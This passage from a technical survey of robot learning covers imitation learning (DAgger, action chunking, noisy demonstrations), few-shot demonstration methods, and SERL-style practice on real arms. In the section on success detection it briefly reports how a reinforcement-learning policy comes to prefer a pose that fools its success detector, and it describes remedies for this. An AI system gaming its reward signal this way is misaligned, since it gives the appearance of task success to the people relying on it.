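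### DAgger

The quadratic term appears because the expert's actions are known only in situations the expert reached. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects them in the situations the learner reaches:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy.
2. Run the policy on the robot and record what it observes.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right at each of those moments.
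4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also control the robot at some randomly chosen steps, since the first policies may make mistakes that lead the robot into situations it would never reach under later ones. Ross and colleagues report that it often works best to have the expert take control only in the first round.

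Their bound for a policy with error ε in the situations that it reaches itself is

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

The term u expresses the assumption about recovery. It is the largest extra cost a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of one step, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1. But no expert can undo a mistake such as dropping a glass, and in such cases u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10.

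The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also assumes that ε is the same for both policies. A DAgger policy has to copy the expert over a wider range of situations, including the unusual ones that early policies produced, so its ε may well be larger. The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant that does not grow with T, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which gives it a single, well-defined minimum. A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in the network's parameters. The 0.1 figure therefore illustrates how the error grows and is not a forecast for a particular robot.

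### Continuous actions

If a demonstrator's command to a robot was 0.500 and the policy's is 0.501, the difference may not matter. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come within about 1/n of the expert's action after n examples and still almost never match it exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, the learner's error rate ε is 1 and the bound εT² is useless. One has to measure the size of the error instead, and the result then depends on how the physical system responds to small deviations.

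Take a system with one number x as its state, where x = 0 is the desired position:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Without correction, any deviation x grows by 20% a step. The expert applies the action u = −0.7x, which halves the deviation at each step. But the expert starts at x = 0 and stays there, so every recorded action is zero and the recordings don't show this feedback. If the learner outputs a constant 0.001, its deviation after t steps is 0.001 × (1.2ᵗ − 1)/0.2. With the expert's feedback added, it would be 0.002 × (1 − 0.5ᵗ).

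| Steps | Deviation without feedback | Deviation with the expert's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 1.18 | 0.002 |

On held-back demonstrations both learners would have an error of 0.001 per step, so the usual check during training could not tell them apart.

This system is unstable without feedback. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it produces. The error can grow at least as fast as 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions. The state here has only one, so a policy with memory could compare its last action with the resulting movement and work out the right feedback during the attempt.

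### Exponential growth in a stable system

A system is stable, in the sense that matters here, if the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. One would expect copying errors to fade too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they need not, under these conditions:

- The states and actions are continuous, and the system is smooth, deterministic and stable, both on its own and under the expert's control.
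- The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the recordings contain no noise.
- The learner has n recorded trajectories and does not know the system's equations. It can neither practise nor ask the expert anything further.
- The learned policy is "simple". It chooses each action from the present state only, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

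The theorem says that there is a family of such problems where a learner can match the expert's actions on the expert's own states to within a constant times εₙ, an error that shrinks as n grows. Yet for every method that produces simple policies, at least one problem in the family has an execution error of at least

C · min(1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where C is a constant, and L and M limit how sharply the policy's action and its slope can change. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. The result holds for behaviour cloning, for inverse reinforcement learning without practice, and for reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, because it depends on the policy and not on how anyone trained it.

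Copying errors can grow even in a stable system if the learner responds to deviations in a way the expert never demonstrated. Suppose the system is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t), which is stable when u = 0, and the demonstrations again cover only x = 0. A learned response of u = 0.3x agrees with every recording but makes the deviation grow by 10% a step. In this system, the learner could avoid that growth by not responding to x at all.

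The proof rules out that option with a pair of two-dimensional systems. The expert's movements near the target lie along one direction and look identical in both systems, so the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it has. Copying those movements changes how the other direction behaves. In one version of the construction, each step multiplies a deviation in the unrecorded direction by 1.125 + a in the first system and by a − 0.969 in the second, where a is the learner's response. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.078, gives a factor of about 1.047 in size in both systems, so the deviation grows nearly 100 times larger after 100 steps. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable but would not copy the expert.

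The team trained policies on a system of this kind. As training went on, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error during execution rose. Over long runs, random commands led to smaller deviations than any learned policy did. Diffusion Policy did better than regression, even though each state had only one correct action. This may partly explain why Pan and colleagues found some advantage for generative policies on benchmarks where demonstrations rarely disagree.

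The theorem concerns the worst problem in a constructed family, and it doesn't show that folding a shirt is such a problem. Its conditions do suggest two changes. One is to use a policy that commits to several actions at once, which isn't simple in the theorem's sense. The other is to use demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain behaviour cloning then avoids exponential error growth, provided that the expert's feedback is stabilising.

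### Why chunks can help

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent this growth in a stable system. The last example shows how. The real system is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t), and the learner has the harmful response u = 0.3x. Suppose it plans its chunks as if the system were x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + u(t). In that imagined system the response works, since the deviation halves at every step. A chunk that begins at deviation x therefore contains the actions 0.3x, 0.15x, 0.075x and so on. On the real system, a chunk of ℓ actions multiplies the deviation by 2 × 0.8^ℓ − 0.5^ℓ:

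| Actions carried out per chunk | Deviation after the chunk, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.33 |

When the policy chooses one action at a time, it reacts to the deviation at every step and makes it larger. When it plans a chunk of actions together, the planned actions fade within the chunk, and the real system's own stability has time to shrink the deviation.

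The theorem requires the physical system to be stable without feedback from the policy, and the policy to be stable in the system it implicitly plans for, even if that system differs from the real one. The chunks must also be long enough, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. When these conditions hold, the squared error along the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. This guarantee applies only if the robot carries out the chunk, not if it predicts 16 actions and uses only the first.

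Robot arms often meet the stability condition because they have a fast low-level controller. The policy sends a target position for the gripper, and the controller pulls the arm towards it many times a second, so a small error in one command doesn't send the arm steadily further away.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task. Their 100 demonstrations came from a trained policy that always took the same action in the same state, and the learner received the full state, so pauses, hidden information and disagreements between demonstrators could not explain any benefit. They trained three networks for each setting and ran each network 50 times. Carrying out somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead made less difference. Success fell again with very long chunks, the longest of which ran for about a second and a half without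 new sensor data. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because they were ordinary chunk predictors whose training did not enforce stability in an imagined system.

Action chunks performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilising low-level controller. We can see why in the 1.2 example, where a small error in the first action of a chunk grows by 20% at each later step and the policy can't respond until the chunk ends.

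Shorter chunks let a robot react sooner, but only if the policy has learned how to react. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict future camera images along with actions. The targets in the training demonstrations were stationary, so the arm was always close to its target late in a demonstration, and the data included no examples of the arm in that position with the target somewhere else.

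The team moved the target and measured how far the predicted grasp moved with it, where 1 means it followed fully. For one model, the average fell from 0.885 at the start of the task to 0.063 after 48 actions. Replanning more often from fresh camera images helped little without demonstrations of how to respond to them. When another model replanned every 8 actions instead of every 24, its successes rose from 30 to 39 of 300 simulated trials on one task with moving targets, and from 64 to 74 of 192 on another.

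### Adding noise to the demonstrations

If a system is unstable without feedback, the demonstrations must include the expert correcting deviations. Suppose that, in the 1.2 example, a computer adds random pushes to the expert's commands, and one push moves x to 0.1. The expert responds with u = −0.07, so the recording now contains a correction that the learner can copy. A rough copy is enough, because any response u = kx with k between −2.2 and −0.2 shrinks the deviation.

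Zhang and colleagues analyse the following procedure:

1. The expert chooses an action.
2. The computer adds random noise and sends the sum to the robot.
3. The recording stores the observation with the expert's action, leaving out the noise.
4. The team collects some demonstrations this way and others without noise, half and half in the main theorem, and trains once on all of them.

Leaving the noise out of the recorded actions makes a large difference. On HalfCheetah, with noise of about 0.4 added to commands that range from −1 to 1, policies trained on the noisy actions failed badly, while policies trained on the expert's intended actions improved.

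The clean demonstrations fill a gap that noise can leave in the data. In a system with many dimensions, random pushes nearly all have about the same size, so the robot is almost always some distance from the expert's path. A policy can then match every noisy demonstration and still be wrong on the path itself. On HalfCheetah, the exact proportion of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

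This remedy requires the system to be stable under the expert's control, though not on its own. The system, the expert and the learned policy must also be smooth, and the noise must be small enough for that smoothness. The squared trajectory error is then at most proportional to T times the squared error on the demonstrations. Simple random noise is enough because it reaches the robot through its commands, as a policy's mistakes do, so it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest.

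Contact violates this theory's assumption of smoothness, because the force changes abruptly when a plug touches the rim of a socket. Random pushes are also a problem in a task with a tolerance of a millimetre, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not suit highly dexterous work. If the demonstrator were human, the recorded action might also respond to a situation that has already passed, because people take a moment to react to a push.

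DART, which Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, also adds noise to the expert's actions, but it works in rounds and shapes the noise according to the errors of the current policy. Zhang and colleagues describe their procedure as a distilled version of DART without the rounds.

### Does the expert need to be asked again?

On the theory above, one round of noisy demonstrations is enough to prevent exponential error growth, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated queries to the expert. They compared this approach with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid. Each method received the same number of expert trajectories, split into five rounds for DAgger and DART. They trained five networks per setting and ran 100 evaluation trajectories. The single round of noisy demonstrations performed about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah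 and was more reliable on the humanoid. The team attribute the humanoid result partly to the poor early policies that DAgger had to learn from, since a humanoid that falls immediately provides few useful situations to label.

The argument for DAgger is that nobody knows in advance which mistakes a policy will make. Noise covers states near the expert's path, and the proof for it relies on the learner staying near that path. If a camera-based policy consistently reaches 5 cm to the left of a shiny cup, small pushes may never produce the view from there, whereas the first round of DAgger would. The same applies when a target moves late in an attempt. DAgger's bound also doesn't require a smooth system, only an expert who can recover from mistakes with little added loss.

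The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues show that further rounds aren't necessary when their conditions hold, but not how much those rounds would add. All the experts in their experiments were trained programs, which can label any situation instantly and consistently. A human expert would need more time and effort for each extra round. It would probably take less effort to collect noisy demonstrations first, where the task tolerates them, and to ask for corrections once it is clear where the policy still fails.

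### Letting a person take over

The labelling that DAgger requires is hard for people. Perhaps 50 times a second, they have to specify the command they would have given to a moving arm they aren't controlling. Operators normally steer by watching how the arm responds to their commands, but here their commands have no effect on it.

Human-gated correction avoids this. A person watches the policy run and, when something looks wrong, takes the controls, steers the robot back and returns control to the policy. The takeover becomes new training data. Kelly and colleagues published this approach in 2019 as HG-DAgger, and HIL-SERL uses similar takeovers during reinforcement learning. Takeovers produce natural demonstrations of recovery and let the person stop the robot from breaking something.

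The main weakness of relying on a person to correct the robot is delay. If a deviation grows by 20% a step at ten steps a second, and the person takes half a second to notice and react, the deviation will be about 2.5 times its original size when the correction begins. After one second, it will be about 6 times its original size. The recordings then show how to recover from large deviations but contain little about correcting small ones early, when it would have been easier.

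The contents of the dataset also depend on the person's judgement. DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert label for every situation the policy visits, but a human-gated dataset contains only those that worried someone enough to step in. A slow drift or a slightly weak grip may go uncorrected, and different people will step in at different moments.

Supervision becomes less productive as the policy improves. If a policy needs help once in 100 attempts and each attempt takes a minute, the person watches for 100 minutes to record a few seconds of correction. Their attention is likely to wander, and they will then react more slowly when the robot needs help. Those few seconds are also a tiny share of the training data, which includes hours of ordinary demonstrations. Developers can give the corrections more weight, but too much may disturb behaviour that already worked.

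The handover from robot to person can add bad data. With a leader–follower system such as ALOHA, the leader arms may be in a different pose from the robot when the person takes over. Unless the software aligns the two first, the robot jerks towards the leader's pose, and the recording stores that jerk as an expert action.

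## How few demonstrations are enough for a new task?

Corrections make a policy more robust, but they take more of the expert's time. Showing the robot a task once would take much less, and for some tasks this already works. The robot needs more demonstrations when the movement has to be precise or when it has to work somewhere new. It needs fewer when it already has data from other tasks, though someone had to collect that data too.

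### Replaying a single demonstration

Suppose a person shows a robot how to pick up a mug by its handle, and the mug later stands somewhere else on the table. The robot can shift the recorded path along with the mug and replay it. This requires a measurement of how the mug has moved, but no trained policy. Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, split the process into the three phases of their title. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, developed it into a system called MT3, which works as follows:

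1. A person puts the gripper in a pose from which the movement can begin, then records the movement together with a short description of the task.
2. When a new instruction arrives, the program selects the recordings of the same action on the same kind of object.
3. Among those, it picks the recording whose object best matches the shape and pose of the object now in view.
4. It estimates the rotation and shift D that would carry the recorded object onto the present one.
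5. It moves the gripper to the pose DT, where T is the starting pose in the recording. Any path will do, so an ordinary motion planner can choose it.
6. It replays the recorded velocities of the gripper without looking at the camera again.

The team recorded one demonstration for each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, about a minute per task. The robot then attempted each task twice, with other objects lying around and the target turned by up to 45 degrees. By the team's own count, it succeeded in 78.25% of these 2,000 trials. On 100 further tasks, with objects that appeared in no demonstration, it succeeded in 68% of 200 trials. These averages are weak evidence about any single task, because even two successes in two trials are compatible with a true success rate of 16%.

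In a smaller experiment with 12 tasks, MT3 with three demonstrations per task outperformed a cloned policy with 50. Each success rate came from 36 trials. MT3 calculates how a movement should change when the object turns, whereas a cloned policy has to learn this from examples. But the cloned policy was still improving quickly between 10 and 50 demonstrations, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data. MT3 always picks one recording, so it can't produce a movement halfway between two stored ones.

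### Giving the demonstration as a prompt

In-context imitation also avoids retraining for the new task, but a neural network chooses the movements. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes how to train such a network:

1. Choose one of many training tasks and draw two demonstrations of it.
2. Give the network the whole of one demonstration, d, and a single observation o from the other.
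3. Adjust the network to predict the action a that followed o, which means maximising log π(a | o, d).
4. Repeat with other pairs and other tasks.

To teach a new task, a person supplies a new demonstration, and the network's parameters don't change, much as a language model can follow an example in its prompt. In *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation* (2020), the demonstration is a video, and the demonstrator may have a different body from the robot.

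Unlike MT3, the network receives new observations as the robot moves, so it can in principle react when an object slips. Training it requires a large set of other tasks, with several demonstrations of each. If the new task is unlike all of them, the network may be unable to interpret the demonstration.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning a VLA on demonstrations of a new task usually uses the same loss as pretraining. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that a pretrained model needs three to five times less task data than a policy trained on that task alone. At that rate, the pretrained model would need 10 to 17 demonstrations where the single-task policy needs 50. The difference grows when the test conditions differ from those in the demonstrations.

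More pretraining data helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a model called GO-1 was fine-tuned and scored on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.28 without pretraining, 0.47 after pretraining on 100,000 demonstrations and 0.58 after a million. The tenfold increase in data closed only about a fifth of the remaining gap to a perfect score. The team fitted a power law to the results with a correlation of −0.99, but the fit rests on four points. For one of these, the model without pretraining, the team had to use the amount of fine-tuning data in place of the amount of pretraining data.

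### The data behind the few demonstrations

The 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0 amount to about five years of full-time work. Kadam and Parsa report "tens of thousands of hours" for π\*0.6, a later model in the series that also learns from its own attempts. They give about 20,000 hours for another model, LingBot-VLA, whose performance on later tasks improved steadily as its pretraining data grew from 3,000 hours to that amount.

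Someone who downloads a finished model can reasonably count only their own demonstrations, since the developers have already supplied the rest. MT3 also depends on data that its demonstration count leaves out, because it uses a pretrained vision network to find the object, although that network didn't need robot recordings. Comparing the totals is difficult because, as Kadam and Parsa found, many papers describe their training data in incompatible units or give no quantity.

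DreamZero, a model from Nvidia, uses much less robot data. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started with a 14-billion-parameter video generator that had already learned from web video. They then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, in 22 places. The model predicts the next camera images o′ and the actions a together, which is equivalent to

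π(o′, a | o, ℓ, q) = π(o′ | o, ℓ, q) · π(a | o, o′, q)

where o is the images so far, ℓ the instruction and q the robot's joint positions. The first factor predicts how the scene should change, and web video contains a lot of information about that. The second factor works out which movements would produce the change. This is the part that needs robot data, and it may be easier to learn than the whole task.

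DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress over 80 attempts at ten tasks missing from its robot data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The best VLA, which had earlier trained on thousands of hours of robot data, averaged 16.3%. VLAs whose only robot data was the same 500 hours DreamZero used made almost no progress, so much of DreamZero's progress probably came from its training on web video.

A model's partial progress score can be much higher than its success rate. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) also describes a separate DreamZero model trained on a public dataset for a one-armed Franka robot. On unseen tasks, this model made 49% progress but finished only 22.5% of attempts (9 of 40).

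Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero adapted to another two-armed robot, the YAM, after 30 minutes of "play data" consisting of 55 recordings of 11 short tasks. They say it then followed instructions to move objects it had not seen in training, including pumpkins and teddy bears. They describe this result only qualitatively, so it can't be compared with the success rates above. The YAM is also similar to the AgiBot, since both have two arms with two-fingered grippers.

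Another experiment did measure the effect of a few demonstrations. The team filmed people doing nine of the unseen tasks eight times each, 12 minutes in total. The videos contained no robot actions, but further training on them together with the original data raised average progress from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so there is a fair chance that the true gain is much smaller. For polished performance on particular tasks, the team collected far more demonstrations: 12 hours for packing fruit, 33 for folding shirts and 40 for clearing tables.

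### Variety and repetition

Fifty demonstrations in one kitchen may teach a robot to pour water there and still leave it helpless in the next kitchen. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured this effect with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 real trials. In the main experiments, people with hand-held grippers poured water and arranged a computer mouse in up to 32 places. The team trained a diffusion policy on different subsets of the recordings and tested it in eight new places, five times in each. A tester gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the team divided the total by the maximum. The results roughly followed

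Y = βX^α

where Y is 1 minus the score, X is the number of training places, objects or place-object pairs, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative.

In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), the water-pouring score rose from 0.14 with one training place to 0.74 with 16. These two scores alone would give an α of about −0.43, meaning that each doubling of the number of places closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to a score of 1. Recording four objects instead of one in each of the 16 places gave almost the same score, 0.73.

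Repeating demonstrations with the same place-object pair helped only up to about 50 per pair. The score levelled off at 400 demonstrations in total with 8 pairs and at 1,600 with 32. Fitting the formula to the total number of demonstrations instead gave a weak correlation.

The team then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new environments with new objects. Collection was quick, but 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places still add up to 1,600 demonstrations of one task.

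In later tests, more varied training data also mostly improved performance. The π0.5 paper varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while holding the number of unique samples fixed, and performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on 500 hours of either varied or repetitive recordings. On simple pick-and-place tasks, it reached 50% progress with the varied data and 33% with the repetitive data.

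*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports a different result for picking up objects with policies trained in simulation. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 helped, even though they all came from the same 5,000 environments. Adding environments while keeping 50,000 demonstrations had little effect. The team notes that each environment contained several rooms, so the smaller sets may already have been quite varied. A power law would also predict small gains at that point. Another possibility is that picking depends more on the object's shape than on the room around it. Experiments that vary quantity and variety separately would help settle this, but Gao and colleagues note that such controlled studies are still rare.

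### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

A robot trained on varied enough data may need no demonstrations of a new task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-billion-parameter VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data includes recordings from many robots, videos of people, and failed or clumsy attempts. Mixing good and bad attempts could teach a policy to average them, so the team labelled recordings with their speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot runs, the prompt specifies high speed, top quality and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, models trained with these labels kept improving as the team added poorer demonstrations, while models trained without the labels could get worse.

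The team had recordings of smaller robots folding laundry, but none of a pair of large UR5e arms doing so. In the team's own tests, π0.7 folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts. The model sometimes replaced the grasp in the recordings with one that suited the larger arms better.

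For longer tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a simple request wasn't enough, and a person had to coach the robot with instructions like "open the air fryer". The team then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy that produces the instructions. The robot could then work alone about as well as it had with the coach, although nobody had recorded new arm movements for the task.

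Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, and often more than 90% for familiar tasks. They warn that it is hard to be sure a task is "unseen" in such a large dataset. Similar kitchen appliances did appear in the videos of people and in outside datasets. Variety seems to matter here too, since removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt performance on short unseen tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

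In late 2026, press reports suggested that a general language model might be able to control a robot without a specialised robot model. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's language model Astra, connected to a robot arm, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The article gives no number of attempts, criterion for success or comparison with another method, so this evidence is anecdotal. Painting is also a forgiving test, since a stroke can be several millimetres off without spoiling the picture. π0.7 has measured results for steering by language, but the language only selects the next step, and a network trained on robot data produces the movements.

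### When one demonstration is enough

A single demonstration is usually enough for a short action on a rigid object that the camera can see clearly, if small errors don't matter. MT3 succeeded more than 80% of the time at wiping, stirring, placing and grasping. Small features can still cause errors. MT3 sometimes failed to detect the spout of a kettle and turned the gripper the wrong way round.

Tight contact raises the number sharply. If MT3 misjudges an object's rotation by 2 degrees, a point 10 cm from the centre of rotation is off by 3.5 mm, and a replayed movement can't correct the error. That is too much for a plug. A cloned policy can correct itself, but it needs many examples to learn how. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured this in simulation with a diffusion policy and found that the number of demonstrations N followed

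log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here P is the clearance between peg and hole, c is the smallest clearance the system can approach, and m and n are constants for a given success rate. For peg insertion, c was 2.35 mm. The team's fitted values, which are consistent with logarithms to base 2, give these numbers:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 | about 2,300 |
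| 7 mm | about 710 | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 305,000 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 | about 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations far beyond any dataset the team used, and each data point came from a single training run. The absolute numbers also depend on the simulated robot and its widely varied scenes. For comparison, ACT needed only 50 demonstrations to insert a real battery reliably. The more useful finding is that adding a wrist camera or using a better demonstrator lowered c, so a better sensor may help more than thousands of extra recordings. Practice can also replace demonstrations, as it did when AutoSERL learned to insert a USB connector.

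Soft materials are difficult because a robot can't see in advance how they will behave. Two backpacks can look alike while one has a much stiffer flap. MT3 often failed to push a book into a backpack because the book had to lift the flap. The robot needs examples of how to respond as the material moves, which a single replayed path can't provide. π0.7 folded shirts on unfamiliar arms without new demonstrations, but it had plenty of folding data from other robots.

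A task with more stages has more chances to fail. *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) describes a way to divide one long demonstration into subtasks and realign the robot before each one. Realignment keeps errors from building up, but every stage still has to work. If each stage succeeded 78% of the time, independently of the others, a robot would complete a five-stage task only 29% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98% at each stage. Real stages aren't independent, because a slightly crooked grasp in one stage affects the next. About a fifth of MT3's failures came from tasks in which the robot was already holding an object, often at a different angle from the one in the demonstration.

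## How does a robot learn by trial and error on its own hardware?

A policy for inserting plugs has to correct small misalignments, but demonstrations contain few of them. A robot that practises encounters them often and learns which movements correct them. SERL, HIL-SERL and AutoSERL, three related systems for robot arms, start learning a task from 1 to 30 demonstrations and learn the rest through practice.

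### Learning from stored attempts

Each step of practice produces a *transition*, which consists of the observation o, the action a, the reward r and the next observation o′. From these, a network learns the value function Q(o, a), an estimate of the discounted reward still to come if the robot takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, built a free software package around this loop:

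1. The policy chooses an action and the robot carries it out.
2. The computer stores the transition.
3. The computer draws a batch of stored transitions, half from practice and half from demonstrations.
4. For each transition, it calculates the target y = r + γQ̄(o′, a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose at o′.
5. It adjusts Q to reduce the squared difference (Q(o, a) − y)².
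6. It adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher Q, with a small bonus for varied actions.

The robot repeats steps 1 and 2 ten times a second, while a separate process runs steps 3 to 6.

Researchers call y the Bellman target. It sets the reward still to come equal to the reward for this step plus the discounted reward from the next step onward. Q̄ is a copy of Q that changes more slowly, which keeps the target from shifting with every adjustment to Q. When an action completes the task, the attempt ends and y equals r.

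Suppose γ is 0.97 and the robot succeeds for the first time after 50 steps. Only the last transition has a reward, so at first its target is 1 and the others stay near zero. Once Q has learned that value, the transition before it gets a target of 0.97, the one before that 0.94, and so on back to 0.22 at the start. The effect of the success moves back one transition at a time, so the computer has to use the same 50 transitions repeatedly. Without storing them, the robot would need many more successes to learn as much.

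The computer can reuse stored transitions after the policy changes because they record what the arm and the plug actually did. Only a′ depends on the policy, and the computer chooses it again for each update. At ten actions a second, an hour of practice yields up to 36,000 transitions. In one HIL-SERL task, inserting a memory card into a computer motherboard, Luo and colleagues collected 32,000 in an hour and a half. That is 53 minutes of practice, and resets, pauses and computing took up the rest of the time. Twenty ten-second demonstrations would supply only 2,000 transitions, but they fill half of every batch from the start, so the computer keeps drawing examples of success even while the robot mostly fails.

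Q is an estimate, and step 6 favours actions whose value Q overestimates. When the robot tries such an action during practice, it gets less reward than predicted and stores a transition that corrects the estimate. A policy trained on a fixed set of recordings doesn't get this correction.

### Walking robots and learned models

A robot can also learn more from each hour of practice by using a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation and reward from the current observation and action. The policy can then practise on predicted transitions as well as real ones. In DayDreamer, published by Philipp Wu and colleagues in 2022, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. Prediction errors compound much as copying errors do, so the policy practised only on short predicted sequences. Another team's *A Walk in the Park*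 then reported walking after 20 minutes without a world model, using many updates from stored transitions.

Walking suits this kind of practice because sensors in the robot's body can measure progress at every step, and a robot that can stand up again needs nobody to reset it. Insertion, by contrast, usually requires camera images, and the reward comes only at the end. The SERL paper lists earlier results for robot arms, including one method that inserted a peg with 70% success after three hours of practice without demonstrations, and another that inserted connectors with 99.8% success after an hour and a half with 25 demonstrations. The tasks and robots differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of the progress.

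### Detecting success

A simulator has the exact position of the plug, but a real robot has to measure whether the plug is in, and that measurement can be wrong. Schoettler and colleagues' robot earned reward for lowering a plug in front of its socket or behind it. Once the plug is near the socket, most of the camera image already matches the picture of a finished insertion, and the last few millimetres, which decide whether the plug makes contact, change few pixels. The electrical test on the USB plug did not reward these near misses, but few tasks have such a test.

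When a robot inserts a component into a circuit board, SERL infers success from the gripper's position, assuming that the component hasn't slipped. For most other tasks, SERL and HIL-SERL use a success detector, a network that predicts from camera images whether the task is complete. To train one for HIL-SERL, a person steers the robot for about five minutes and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The trained detectors were right 95% to 99% of the time on test data. A detector that always reported failure would be right 83% of the time on examples in the same proportion, so these figures are less reassuring than they sound.

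A robot trained by reinforcement learning also tends to exploit its detector's mistakes. Suppose inserting the memory card takes 48 steps, but the robot can reach a tilted pose in 20 steps that the detector wrongly classifies as success. With γ = 0.97, the real insertion is worth 0.24 at the start of an attempt and the tilted pose 0.56. Even if the detector makes this mistake only half the time, the pose is worth 0.28, so the robot will learn to prefer it.

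The HIL-SERL team collects extra examples of cases the detector gets wrong. SERL also offers VICE, a method that adds every situation the policy reaches to the detector's examples of failure and retrains the detector after each round. A pose that fooled the detector soon stops earning reward. Genuine successes get the failure label too, but they also appear among the examples of success, so the detector should still rate them above the rest.

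### Resets, wear and breakage

After each attempt, someone or something has to pull the plug out before the robot can try again. Stanford lecture slides (2025) give this as a reason why robots that learn by practice still need human supervision. A plug that stays in the gripper is easy to reset, because the arm can back out along a programmed path. For HIL-SERL's cable-clipping and timing-belt tasks, a person reset the scene by hand. SERL can also train two policies together, one that moves an object from the right-hand bin to the left and one that moves it back, so that each success sets up the next attempt. This cycle stops if the object falls on the floor.

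Practice wears out the robot, and exploratory movements can damage it or its surroundings. Padalkar (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, reduces both problems by using the demonstrations to decide how freely the robot may experiment. The robot tries larger variations where the recorded paths differ and stays close to them where they agree. A real arm learned to join a BNC connector, a type used on coaxial cables, in 45 attempts on average. A path learned from the demonstrations alone had failed at this task.

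SERL instead limits the force through the low-level controller, which pulls the arm towards each target position from the policy. The controller acts like a spring, so a target deep inside a hard surface would produce a large force. To prevent this, the controller keeps the target within a small distance of the arm. It runs a thousand times a second, or 100 times per command, and measures that distance from the arm's current position each time. If the limit is 0.1 mm, the arm can therefore still move up to 10 mm between commands in free space. When a circuit board blocks the arm, the target stays within 0.1 mm of it and the force stays low. This protects the pins of a connector, but the arm could still sweep a glass off the table.

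### SERL's results

The SERL team gave the robot 20 demonstrations of each task. It learned to insert the circuit-board component in 20 minutes and to press a cable into a clip in 31 minutes. The two policies for moving an object between bins took 105 minutes in total to learn. The team reported that the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Policies trained to imitate 100 demonstrations succeeded about a tenth as often with the component, a fifth as often with the cable and a little over half as often with the object.

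Researchers at the University of Washington also set up the software on their own arm in less than three hours. In 19 minutes, their robot learned to insert a 3D-printed peg. It then succeeded in 100 of 100 trials, a result whose exact 95% confidence interval starts at about 96%. The results therefore don't depend on one laboratory's equipment.

### Adding human corrections

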